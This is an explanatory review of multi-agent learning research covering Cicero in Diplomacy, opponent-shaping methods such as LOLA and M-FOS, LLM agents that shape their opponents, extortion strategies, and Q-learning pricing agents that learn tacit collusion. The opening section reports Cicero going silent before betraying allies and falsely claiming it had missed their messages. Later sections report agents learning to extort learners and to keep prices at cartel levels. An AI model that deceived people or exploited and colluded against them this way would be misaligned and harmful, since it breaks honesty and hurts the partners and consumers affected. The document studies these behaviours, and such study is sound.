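In the full game of Diplomacy, players negotiate privately before each turn. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, which Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2022, presented Cicero, the agent Zijlstra had worked on. Cicero combined a language model with a planning system similar to that of Diplodocus. The language model learned from 12.9 million messages people exchanged in more than 40,000 online games, and the planning system trained through self-play with a penalty for straying too far from human moves.

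Before writing to another player, Cicero planned its own move for that turn and the move it would try to get the recipient to make. Its language model then wrote messages that matched this plan. This made Cicero largely honest about its plans, but it also risked warning a player about an attack, so a filter rejected messages that it estimated would lower the value of Cicero's planned move.

According to Zijlstra, the combination meant that Cicero usually stopped writing to players it was about to betray. The filter rejected every honest message because it would have given away the attack. Cicero also sometimes failed to answer an ally who had turned down its plan and proposed one that suited Cicero less. On the next turn, it often apologised and claimed not to have seen the message in time. The ally often accepted this and kept working with Cicero, at least if Cicero didn't use the excuse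 repeatedly.

The silence is better described as a consequence of Cicero's design than as something Cicero learned, which is how Dharna and colleagues present it. Cicero's developers built the filter to block messages that would hurt its play, although the filter relied on values learned through self-play. The excuse is closer to an unplanned behaviour. Zijlstra presumes that it came from the training data, where people often say such things after a silence. The efforts to keep Cicero honest concerned its planned moves, so they did not cover an excuse about a missed message.

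Cicero did well with this mixture of honesty and silence. Over 40 online games against people who had not been told they were facing an AI, it averaged 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its opponents. But it did not learn that honesty helps in the long run. According to Zijlstra, Cicero was made honest because a player loses others' trust with every lie. Cicero itself modeled only how a message would affect the current turn's moves, not how it might affect a relationship later in the game.

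## Reciprocity and extortion: agents that influence what others learn

An agent that uses opponent shaping takes into account what others will learn, whereas Cicero considers only the current turn. Most experiments with opponent shaping use the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which agents have learned both tit-for-tat and extortion.

### Why ordinary learners end up defecting

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Agents remembered only the previous round, so each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the round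 before.

Two independent learners averaged a reward of −1.98 per round, which is almost complete mutual defection. They didn't learn to cooperate, even though they valued future rewards enough to make cooperation sustainable. Their discount factor was 0.96, and with these payoffs tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation at any value above 0.5.

A simplified version of the game shows why. Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability b after its partner defects and b + s after its partner cooperates, so that s measures how strongly it reciprocates. The partner cooperates with probability q in every round. Without discounting, the average payoffs are:

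- Agent 1: −2 − (b + sq) + 2q
- Partner: −2 − q + 2(b + sq)

If q stays fixed, agent 1 loses by raising either b or s, so following its own gradient makes it less cooperative and less reciprocal. The partner gains from cooperating more only if s is above ½. Agents that start with random policies rarely reciprocate that strongly, so both learn to defect.

### LOLA: anticipating the next update

Foerster and colleagues' method, known as LOLA, takes into account that q will change. An ordinary learner adjusts its parameters θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its expected discounted reward given both agents' current parameters. A LOLA agent instead raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its expected reward after the opponent's next update. The calculation has three steps:

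1. Predict the update. LOLA treats the opponent as an ordinary learner, so Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂, where ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to the opponent's parameters and η is the size of its learning step.
2. Estimate what the update is worth to agent 1. For a small update, its new expected reward is about V₁ + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁.
3. Differentiate this with respect to θ₁. Because Δθ₂ itself depends on θ₁, the usual gradient ∇₁V₁ gains an extra term:

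η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ (∇₁∇₂V₂)

The factor ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 gains when the opponent's policy changes, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how much a change in agent 1's policy alters the direction in which the opponent learns.

In the simplified game, agent 1 gains 2 − s per unit increase in q. The partner's incentive to raise q is 2s − 1, which grows by 2 for each unit of s. LOLA therefore adds 2η(2 − s) to agent 1's gradient for s and nothing to its gradient for b. If s starts at 0 and q at 0.5, LOLA changes the gradient for s from −0.5 to −0.5 + 4η. When η is above ⅛, this gradient is positive, so the agent learns to reciprocate more while cooperating less with a defector, which moves it towards tit-for-tat. With a smaller η, it still learns to reciprocate less.

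Foerster and colleagues ran 50 training runs of each pairing, both with exact gradients and with gradients estimated from play:

| Pairing | Average reward per round | Agreement with tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners, exact | −1.98 | 20.8% |
| Two LOLA agents, exact | −1.06 | 81.0% |
| Two ordinary learners, estimated | −1.98 | 20.0% |
| Two LOLA agents, estimated | −1.17 | 66.4% |

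The percentages can't be the share of runs that ended in cooperation. If a fifth of the ordinary pairs had cooperated, their average would have been about −1.8.

This is good evidence of enforced cooperation. A deviation test isn't needed because the five probabilities show how each agent responds to defection. After a round in which only one LOLA agent defected, that agent was most likely to cooperate next, and the other was most likely to defect.

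A LOLA agent also did better against an ordinary learner than another ordinary learner did. The LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and its opponent −1.54, while two ordinary learners averaged −1.99 each in the same test. An agent designed to anticipate LOLA's own updates did worse against LOLA (−1.17) than a second LOLA agent did (−1.04). Foerster and colleagues took this as an encouraging sign that LOLA was hard to exploit, but they had tried only gradient-based methods.

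LOLA requires access to the opponent's parameters, which a real competitor would be unlikely to reveal. The researchers also tested a version in which agents estimate each other's policies from past play. They used the Coin Game, where a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Ordinary learners took coins without regard to colour. About 80 percent of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour when they had each other's parameters, compared with about 60 percent when they had to estimate each other's policies.

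### Extortion with a fixed strategy

Tit-for-tat gives both players about the same score. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player can instead enforce an unequal split. They used payoffs of 5 for a lone defector, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator. One of their strategies guarantees that, over a long game,

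(own score − 1) = 3 × (other's score − 1)

whatever the other player does. The extortioner's surplus over the mutual-defection payoff is therefore always three times its partner's. The strategy needs only the four probabilities in this table:

| Last round (extortioner, partner) | Probability of cooperating next | Change from last move | (Own payoff − 1) − 3 × (partner's payoff − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
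| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Cooperated, defected | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Defected, cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The "change" column is the probability that the extortioner cooperates next minus its last move, counted as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling. Every entry in the last column is 26 times the change beside it, so that column must average zero too, which gives the equation above. Press and Dyson proved it using a matrix determinant that equals zero, which is why such strategies are called zero-determinant strategies.

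If the partner always defects, both players end up averaging 1 point per round. If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7/11 of rounds, so the partner averages 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91, and the extortioner about 3.73. The partner scores more by cooperating, but the extortioner gains three points for every point the partner gains.

Press and Dyson simulated an extortioner that demanded five times its partner's surplus, playing against a partner that adjusted its policy in small steps to raise its own score. In all ten versions shown, the partner's score rose to its maximum of 1.59 and the extortioner's to 3.94. They considered this outcome likely in general but did not prove it. Raising the multiple shrinks the partner's reward for cooperating towards zero, which limits how much the extortioner can demand. At a multiple of 1, the split is equal, and tit-for-tat is one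 of the strategies that enforce it.

Extortion fails against another extortioner. If each player's surplus must be three times the other's, both surpluses must be zero, so both players get 1. Extortion may also fail against a player who realises that the extortioner could change its strategy and refuses to cooperate until it does. But people don't always hold out. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory games between people and computer programs. When the games were long enough and people knew they were playing a computer, extortionate programs outscored generous ones, and by the end more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation.

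### M-FOS: learning to exploit a learner

Press and Dyson derived their strategies mathematically. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) trained an agent that found similar ones. Their method, M-FOS, adds an outer game around the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each move of the outer game, M-FOS chooses a policy for a whole episode of the dilemma, and the opponent then updates its own policy. The outer game lasts 100 moves, which cover the opponent's entire learning run, and M-FOS is trained to maximize its total reward over that run. It can therefore learn to give up reward early to make the opponent easier to exploit later.

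M-FOS doesn't need to know how the opponent learns, though in the prisoner's dilemma it could see the opponent's current policy. Lu and colleagues trained it both with proximal policy optimisation and with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the best. Using the same payoffs as the LOLA experiments, they got these average rewards, with M-FOS's first:

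| Opponent | Policy optimisation | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.745, −1.69 |
| LOLA | −1.03, −1.02 | −0.73, −2.09 |

For each opponent, the paper's main results give the better of M-FOS's scores from two training methods, including a clear win over LOLA. The appendix shows that M-FOS won only when trained with the genetic algorithm. When it was trained with policy optimisation, M-FOS and LOLA cooperated. LOLA can therefore be exploited, contrary to what the earlier tests had suggested.

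The ordinary learner scored −2.14, worse than the −2 it could have secured by always defecting. This therefore went beyond Press and Dyson's extortion, in which the partner gains by giving in. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperative enough, then alternated between an extortionate policy and plain defection. The learner changed its policy too slowly to keep up. Lu and colleagues also tested an opponent that had access to M-FOS's next policy and played approximately the best reply to it. Against this opponent, M-FOS could not exploit slow learning, and its policy came close to zero-determinant extortion and earned −0.71.

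When two M-FOS agents met, they averaged −1.01 each and mostly played tit-for-tat. Lu and colleagues had first trained each agent against ordinary learners, then gradually replaced those learners with the other M-FOS agent.

Results also depended on the opponent's algorithm and on who committed first. In a version of Chicken where each player loses 100 in a collision, two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 because each tried to force the other to swerve. *COLA (2022)* calls this behaviour "arrogant", since each agent updates as if it can shape its opponent without being shaped in return. M-FOS lost to LOLA in this game, −0.94 to 0.87, when it started from a random policy, but won 0.5 to −1.5 when it could also learn its opening policy.

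M-FOS is also limited in practice because it trains by restarting its opponent and playing through the opponent's learning many times, which a real rival would be unlikely to allow.

### When mutual extortion becomes cooperation

Surprisingly, agents trained to exploit learners end up cooperating with each other, even though two fixed extortioners would both get the mutual-defection payoff. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. An agent facing an extortionate policy can raise its own reward by cooperating more. If both agents start with such policies and both keep learning, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

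Their experiments support this account. Agents that had already learned to extort ordinary learners became cooperative when they trained against each other. Cooperation also emerged in a mixed group of ordinary learners and shaping agents, but a group of only shaping agents kept defecting against each other. The ordinary learners were needed because they visibly changed in response to how others treated them, which made it worthwhile for the shaping agents to move away from constant defection.

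The same explanation applies to LOLA. Meulemans and colleagues found that LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few updates ahead but earned little when they looked many ahead. To find out why, the researchers froze a policy trained with 20 updates of look-ahead and trained a new ordinary learner against it. The frozen policy extorted the learner, so the low scores came from two agents trying to extort each other, not from unconditional defection.

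The researchers then replaced the five-number policies with sequence models, neural networks that choose actions from a long record of past play. Shaping agents trained with the researchers' own method still extorted ordinary learners and cooperated with each other. With the M-FOS learning rule, the whole group ended up defecting. According to Meulemans and colleagues, this happened because M-FOS gives too much weight to reward in the current episode and too little to reward after the opponent has learned. M-FOS's success in the small game therefore doesn't show that it will work with larger policies.

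They also tested their method in a two-player game in which apples grow faster when somebody cleans a polluted river. Agents can temporarily freeze each other with a beam like the one in Gathering. The shaping agents got ordinary learners to do more of the cleaning and fire the beam less. The shaping agents were exploiting the ordinary learners, who still earned more than they did against agents trained with other methods. Two shaping agents divided the cleaning more fairly and fired less than pairs trained with those other methods.

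### Shaping without a special method

An agent can also learn within a single episode through in-context learning. A sequence model may adapt to its opponent as the record of play grows, even though its parameters stay fixed. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is enough to produce cooperation without LOLA, M-FOS or similar methods.

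The researchers trained agents with ordinary reinforcement learning on games of 100 rounds. Half of an agent's games were against another learning agent, and half were against fixed strategies with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. Agents had to work out from an opponent's play which kind it was. They learned to cooperate with each other under both of the training algorithms tested.

Two changes to the set-up each led to mutual defection instead. In one, the agents were told at the start what kind of opponent they had, so they didn't need to infer it. In the other, they trained only against another learning agent. This second comparison also left out one algorithm's usual initial training on varied strategies, so it isolates the effect of the opponents slightly less cleanly.

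Weis and colleagues tested the proposed mechanism in stages. They first trained an agent only against fixed strategies, and it learned to find a good reply to each within an episode. They then froze that agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. When two of these extortioners trained together, they became more cooperative within episodes and from one episode to the next.

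This is strong evidence for the mechanism in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because the researchers produced each stage separately. The agents also didn't need access to each other's parameters or learning rules, a requirement that is one of LOLA's main limits. But some of the researchers also worked on the 2024 paper, so this isn't an independent confirmation. The game also still has only two players and two actions.

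### Language models as shapers and targets

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted M-FOS's approach to language models. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, and each chose its action by producing a single token. The opponent updated its parameters after every 20-round episode, while the shaper updated only after five episodes. The shaper's prompt included a running count of past outcomes.

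| Average reward per round | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In matching pennies, one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin and the other wins if they differ. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a summary of past play, it did not learn to shape its opponent, so the shaper's advantage did not come just from having more information. The shaper's results in the three competitive games also held up when opponents' initial tendencies to cooperate, swerve or choose heads were varied.

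The opponent's 0.10 in the prisoner's dilemma is far below the 1 it could have secured by defecting. In matching pennies, it could have averaged zero by choosing at random. As with M-FOS, the shaper exploited its opponent's failure to learn rather than making compliance the opponent's best option. Perhaps the opponent had become so likely to cooperate that it rarely tried defecting, and so had little chance to learn that defecting gave a higher payoff. Training the opponent further against the frozen shaper would show how long the exploitation lasts.

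The effect of shaping on the opponent depends on the shaper's objective. In another version of the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers changed only the shaper's reward, so that mutual cooperation became its best outcome. The shaper then led its opponent to cooperate, and the opponent's average rose from 1.00 to 2.86.

Advantage Alignment, the method that did well in the harvest game, builds reciprocity more directly into training. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping (2026)* gives its formula. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent could have expected. For two agents, the method replaces agent 1's advantage at time t with

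A₁(t) + βd · [Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ dᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)] · A₂(t)

where d is the discount factor and β sets the strength of shaping. The bracket adds up how well earlier rounds went for agent 1, with recent rounds counting most. If they went well, training reinforces actions that benefit agent 2, and if they went badly, it reinforces actions that harm agent 2. Tit-for-tat-like behaviour is therefore less of a surprise here than it was with LOLA.

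*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models (2025)* applied the method to Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a somewhat larger model. Over eight training runs, the agents earned close to the cooperative payoff with each other and with a partner that always cooperated, and they defected against one that always defected. In a more complex game about dividing goods, they also avoided exploitation by agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. These tests all used partners that had finished learning. A harder test would pair the agents with a shaper like the one Garcia Segura and colleagues built, while both keep learning.

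## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

In the LOLA experiments, two ordinary learners ended up defecting on each other, even though each could see what the other had done in the previous round. Ordinary learners did better in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), where independent Q-learning agents set prices for competing firms. The agents could not communicate and each learned only from its own profit, yet together they earned most of the extra profit a cartel would have made. Competition law mainly targets explicit agreements between firms, which these agents did not make.

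### The market

Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to make. In every period, both firms set a price at the same moment, and customers choose between the two products and buying nothing. The quantity that firm i sells is

qᵢ = e^((2 − pᵢ)/μ) / [ 1 + e^((2 − p₁)/μ) + e^((2 − p₂)/μ) ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and μ, set at 0.25, measures how different the products seem to customers. Under this standard model, called logit demand, a firm that undercuts its rival attracts some of the rival's customers but not all of them. The firm's profit is (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ.

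If the firms met only once, the Nash equilibrium price would be about 1.47. The price that maximises their joint profit, the monopoly price, is about 1.93. In a critique of the experiment, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, calculated the profits for firms that choose between these two prices only:

| | Rival charges 1.93 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm charges 1.93** | 0.338, 0.338 | 0.118, 0.368 |
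| **Firm charges 1.47** | 0.368, 0.118 | 0.223, 0.223 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If firms can choose from more prices, a smaller cut is even more profitable. When its rival charges the monopoly price, a firm's best one-period cut is to about 1.66, which raises its profit from 0.34 to 0.41. If the rival responded by charging 1.47 forever, the firm would earn 0.22 in every later period, so the cut would be profitable overall only if the firm's discount factor were below about 0.4. The agents' discount factor was 0.95, so an enforced cartel was possible in theory.

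Each agent chose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97 and observed both firms' prices from the previous period. There were therefore 225 possible states, and the agent had to estimate 3,375 values, one for each price in each state. Agents set all their prices at random at first, and the random share then shrank as e^(−βt), where t is the number of periods played. In the version that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, β was 0.000004, so an agent chose 67 percent of its prices at random after 100,000 periods and about 2 percent after a million.

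The researchers measured the outcome with a profit index:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π is the average profit per firm after training, π_N is the profit at the Nash equilibrium of the one-period game, and π_M is the profit at the monopoly price. The index is 0 at the competitive outcome and 1 at the monopoly outcome. For example, an average profit of 0.3200 gives an index of (0.3200 − 0.2229)/(0.3375 − 0.2229), or about 0.85.

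A high index can make prices seem closer to the monopoly level than they are, because profit changes little near that level. Two firms that both charged 1.77 would score about 0.86, but that price is only about two-thirds of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price.

### What the agents learned

Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and β, with 1,000 training sessions for each. They treated a session as finished when neither agent's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods. Nearly all sessions finished, after about 400,000 to several million periods. The average profit index was between 0.7 and 0.9 across the combinations, and 0.85 in the version they studied closely.

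The agents settled on the same constant price in 28 percent of sessions and on different constant prices in 37 percent. In the rest, prices cycled, usually every two periods.

The researchers checked whether the agents earned high profits only because they had failed to find a better option. They calculated each agent's best reply to its rival's final strategy, taking all later consequences into account. In about half of the sessions, both agents were already playing a best reply at the prices they had settled on. On average, an agent could have gained only 0.2 percent by switching to its best reply.

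This result is more informative than the profit index. At such prices, a firm can always raise its immediate profit by undercutting its rival. If undercutting would not raise its long-run profit, the reason must be the rival's response.

### The deviation test

Calvano and colleagues took pairs of trained pricing agents and forced one agent to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its own price in the next period, and prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 percent of cases, the agent that made the forced cut lost profit overall.

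Take the sessions in which both agents had settled on a price of 1.78, and suppose one of them cuts to 1.58:

- In the period of the cut, its profit rises from about 0.32 to 0.35.
- In the next period, the rival lowers its price by 13 percent, to about 1.54. The first agent, now following its learned strategy again, charges about the same. Each earns roughly 0.25.
- Prices then recover over several periods.

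The first agent gains 0.03 and then loses 0.07 in the next period. Including the slow recovery, the price cut reduces its total discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent.

The size of the rival's response hardly depended on the size of the cut. After a small cut, both agents then charged even less than the deviating agent had. Calvano and colleagues argue that a punishment could work this way, whereas a system simply returning to its resting point would not first move further away from it. Across the combinations of learning settings, harsher responses tended to go with higher profits (correlation 0.76).

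None of the agents learned to charge low prices forever after a deviation. Agents kept trying random prices during training, so a pair that responded to deviations that way would soon have become stuck at low profits. In 92 percent of sessions, the agents learned to return to their usual prices from every one of the 225 possible states.

### More firms and less favourable conditions

Calvano and colleagues then changed the market and the agents, one feature at a time:

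| Change | Profit index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| Three firms | 0.64 |
| Four firms | 0.56 |
| One firm's cost halved | 0.76 |
| One firm's cost cut by three-quarters | 0.71 |
| Large random changes in demand | 0.70 |
| 100 prices to choose from | 0.70 |
| Discount factor of 0.35 | 0.16 |

Economic theory predicts that a cartel is harder to sustain with more firms, but the decline may also have another cause. With four firms, each agent had to estimate more than 750,000 values without any extra exploration. When agents in three-firm markets explored for longer, their index rose from 0.64 to about 0.75.

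Unequal costs had a smaller effect. Maximising joint profit would have required the firm with higher costs to sell less, and the other firm had no way to compensate it. The agents instead reached prices that gave the higher-cost firm a disproportionate share of the gain and left joint profit somewhat below its maximum.

Patience had the largest effect on the index, which fell smoothly to 0.16 as the discount factor fell. Part of that 0.16 came from the price grid, since two firms that charged the first available price above the Nash price would score about 0.12. When the discount factor dropped below 0.35, the index rose slightly, which theory does not predict. The researchers suggest that the discount factor also changes how quickly new experience replaces old estimates.

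In another version, one firm entered and left the market at random, staying for an average of 1,000 or 10,000 periods. The index fell below 0.6, and fewer than 10 percent of sessions reached a Nash equilibrium. The punishments were mild, so price cuts were often profitable.

This version does not test predatory pricing, in which a firm accepts low profits for a while to drive a rival out or keep a new one from entering. Prices did not affect when the firm entered or left, so the agents had nothing to gain from this strategy. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about whether pricing agents learn preemptive exclusion. An experiment could test this by having firms leave after sustained losses, or by having a potential entrant decide whether to enter based on current prices.

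### Taking turns to set prices

Real firms rarely change prices at exactly the same moment. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) had two Q-learning agents take turns setting prices and found that they could still reach cartel outcomes that were Nash equilibria.

The products were identical, so the firm with the lower price got all the customers. Production cost nothing, and customers bought 1 − p units in total at a price of p. Joint profit was highest at a price of 0.5, which gave each firm a profit of 0.125. An agent saw only its rival's current price, but it could still respond to a cut because that price stayed in place until the rival's next turn.

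In the main experiment, agents chose from seven prices. After 500,000 periods of training, 667 of 1,000 pairs were in a Nash equilibrium with profits above the competitive benchmark, and 241 of those were earning the maximum joint profit. The benchmark was about 0.061 per firm rather than zero because, when firms take turns setting prices, they undercut each other until one raises its price and the cycle restarts, even in the most competitive equilibrium Klein considered.

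Klein also ran a deviation test on the 241 most profitable pairs. Forcing one agent to cut its price set off a price war, which cost that agent more than it had gained from the cut. Prices then returned to the monopoly level. In each pair the price jumped back all at once, but the average across pairs rose gradually because the jumps came at different times.

With 25 prices to choose from, almost no pairs reached a Nash equilibrium. Their prices repeatedly fell in small steps and then jumped up. The same agent always made the jump and lost sales, while its rival kept the lower price and earned more. Profits stayed above the benchmark on average, but the agent that earned less could have done better with a different strategy. High average profits in this version are therefore not good evidence of an enforced cartel.

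*Collusion and Artificial Intelligence* extends Klein's model by adding uncertainty about the market. Profits remained above the competitive level, but stable prices and regular cycles appeared only when uncertainty was not too large. When it was larger, the only pattern was price wars.

### High prices without punishment

Learning agents can also keep prices high when neither would punish the other for cutting its price. Banchio and Mantegazza describe one way this happens, which they call spontaneous coupling, in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022).

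Suppose two Q-learners play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The agents have no memory and their estimates cover only the current round's reward, so each keeps two estimates, one for cooperating and one for defecting. The learning rate is 0.1, and early experience has left both agents with estimates of 2 for cooperating and 2.05 for defecting.

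1. Both defect and earn 1. Their estimates for defecting fall to 1.945.
2. Cooperating now has the higher estimate, so both cooperate and earn 3. Their estimates for cooperating rise to 2.1.
3. Both keep cooperating, and those estimates climb towards 3. Their estimates for defecting stay at 1.945, because an agent updates only the action it takes.

Defecting would now earn 4, but an agent can discover this only by trying it at random. Its estimate for defecting would rise above 3 after about seven such tries, each made while the other agent cooperated. The agent would then start defecting regularly, its partner would soon stop cooperating, and both would do badly until their estimates happened to coincide again. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes this alternation between cooperation and defection, and Banchio and Mantegazza proved that it occurs at moderate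 rates of random exploration.

A deviation test distinguishes this from an enforced cartel. If an experimenter makes one agent defect once during the cooperative phase, its partner's estimate for cooperating drops from 3 to 2.7, still well above 1.945. The partner keeps cooperating, and the deviating agent gains 1.

The effect also depends on how agents update their estimates. Suppose that after every round, each agent also updated its estimate for the action it didn't choose, using the payoff that action would have earned. In the first round, cooperating would have earned 0, so its estimate would fall to 1.8. Defecting would still have the higher estimate, at 1.945, and neither agent would ever switch. Banchio and Mantegazza found that coupling disappears when agents learn from unchosen actions in this way or explore more carefully.

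Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices became competitive when agents also learned from the profits other prices would have earned, according to den Boer and colleagues. A firm whose agent learns this way needs some estimate of how customers would have responded to those other prices. Abada and Lambin suggested that too little exploration was one cause of what they called "seemingly collusive outcomes".

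Calvano and colleagues recognised from the start that learning agents might restrict competition without relying on a threat of punishment. They cite an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning firms chose how much to produce. Those firms restricted output even more when they had no memory and no concern for the future, so the restriction could hardly have depended on a threat of punishment. But in Calvano and colleagues' own pricing game, agents without memory earned only slightly more than the grid of allowed prices alone would explain.

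This is evidence that coupling did not cause the high prices, but removing an agent's memory changes more than its ability to punish. An agent without memory has 15 values to learn instead of 3,375, so it tries each price far more often, and its lower profits may partly reflect better learning. The best-reply calculation is more convincing, because agents that had overlooked a profitable price cut could have gained much more than 0.2 percent.

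### What a price war can prove

den Boer and colleagues object to the deviation test itself. Averages, they point out, can hide very different patterns in individual sessions, as they did for the recovery in Klein's experiment. They also construct a pair of strategies that passes the test without being an enforced cartel.

In this example, firms A and B each choose between the high monopoly price and the low Nash price. Both normally charge the high price and switch to the low one only after A has undercut B. If an experimenter forces A to undercut, both firms charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. A loses by deviating, just as it would in an enforced cartel. But B could undercut A in every period and A would never respond.

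The example shows that a price war after one firm's cut is not enough to establish a Nash equilibrium. Pairs like this one are less likely to explain the original results. The agents in that experiment started out identical, so if such pairs were common, about half of the forced cuts should have been made by a firm like B and gone unpunished. But the cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. Firm B could also raise its profit by about 9 percent by always undercutting, which does not fit the original experiment's average possible gain of 0.2 percent.

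den Boer and colleagues also trained Q-learners that had only these two prices. With so few options, they could list every possible strategy, and they found three kinds of equilibrium:

- both firms always charge the low price;
- both charge the high price until one deviates, then the low price forever;
- both charge the high price after a period in which their prices matched, and the low price after one in which they differed.

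The second and third kinds of equilibrium involve punishment. About 43 percent of the pairs learned one of these, nearly always the third, and 53 percent did not reach any equilibrium. Yet both firms charged the high price about 75 percent of the time, which means many of the high prices came from pairs that had learned neither punishing equilibrium. When the firms reduced their random pricing 10 or 100 times more slowly, about 55 percent of pairs learned one of the two.

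This is a serious objection to the claim that such agents systematically learn to punish. However, the definition of equilibrium here is strict, because it requires a best reply in every state, including states the agents no longer reach. Two firms that play tit-for-tat would not qualify, because after a deviation they would undercut each other in turn when forgiving would earn more. But neither could profit from the first cut, so they would still be an enforced cartel in the sense used in this literature. Some of the 53 percent may be such pairs.

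Even a genuine price cut by the rival may not be a punishment, because a firm that cares only about its current profit will usually lower its price somewhat when a competitor does. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, measured how much of the response this could explain. A firm maximizing current profit would lower its price by 0.29 to 0.44 times the initial cut, depending on the prices, whereas the Q-learners lowered theirs by 1.3 times the initial cut. The deviation was again unprofitable. The response was about three times what ordinary competition would produce, which supports the original interpretation.

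It is less clear what the agents had learned to respond to. Den Boer and colleagues recommend also testing permanent price cuts and price increases, and they cite work by Epivent and Lambin that found pricing patterns that suggested a failure to compete more than collusion. In the one session that Calvano and colleagues mapped in full, prices first moved to a low level from every state except the usual one, even when a firm had raised its price, which a cartel would not need to punish. The agents in that session may have learned to charge low prices after anything unusual. This rule still deters undercutting, but it is cruder than a strategy that specifically punishes cheating.

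### Whether firms would use such agents

The other main criticism is that the profits from high prices came far too late to matter under the firms' own stated objective, total discounted profit. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that with a discount factor of 0.95, everything a firm earns after the first 165 periods adds less than 0.1 percent to that total. The agents needed at least 400,000 periods to finish learning.

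Agents earned more than the competitive profit in those first 165 periods only because they chose prices almost entirely at random and 13 of the 15 available prices were above the Nash price. Random pricing therefore earned a profit of 0.28 per period, compared with 0.22 at the Nash equilibrium. If the available prices had been spread evenly around the Nash price, random pricing would have earned 0.17.

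In the two-price game, the share of agent pairs that learned an equilibrium with punishment fell to zero as the agents were made more patient, with a discount factor approaching 1.

These calculations bear on whether a firm would benefit from letting such an agent learn in a real market, but they do not change how a pair behaves once trained. Calvano and colleagues suggest that firms could train their agents in simulation first, and they tested how well the learning would carry over by pairing trained agents with new partners. The profit index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, which shows that each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. The index then rose again, and the new pairs settled at a somewhat lower profit. Settling took less than a tenth of the original time, but still much longer than 165 periods. Den Boer and colleagues add that a firm cannot learn its customers' real demand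 from a simulation.

A competitor might also use something other than Q-learning. den Boer and colleagues tested Exp3, a simple method that makes a price more likely the more it has earned so far. The table shows each firm's discounted profit on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 the monopoly level, with a discount factor of 0.9999:

| | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
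| **Firm uses Q-learning** | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| **Firm uses Exp3** | 0.62 | 0.37 |

The choice of algorithm is a prisoner's dilemma too. Both firms do better if both use Q-learning than if both use Exp3, but each does better by switching to Exp3. But this result mostly reflects how slowly the Q-learners learn. The comparison covers about 84,500 periods, and the Q-learners were still choosing at least 71 percent of their prices at random throughout. It doesn't show whether Exp3 could exploit a Q-learner that had finished training.

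Evidence on more advanced learning methods is mixed. Den Boer and colleagues cite several papers that report collusive behaviour with such methods, but also one by Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov in which greater sophistication led agents to defect to competitive prices. The version of *Artificial Collusion* published in *Management Science* notes that in the Q-learning experiments both firms used the same algorithm with the same settings and prices, and started at the same time. It argues that so much coordination would itself suggest an explicit agreement.

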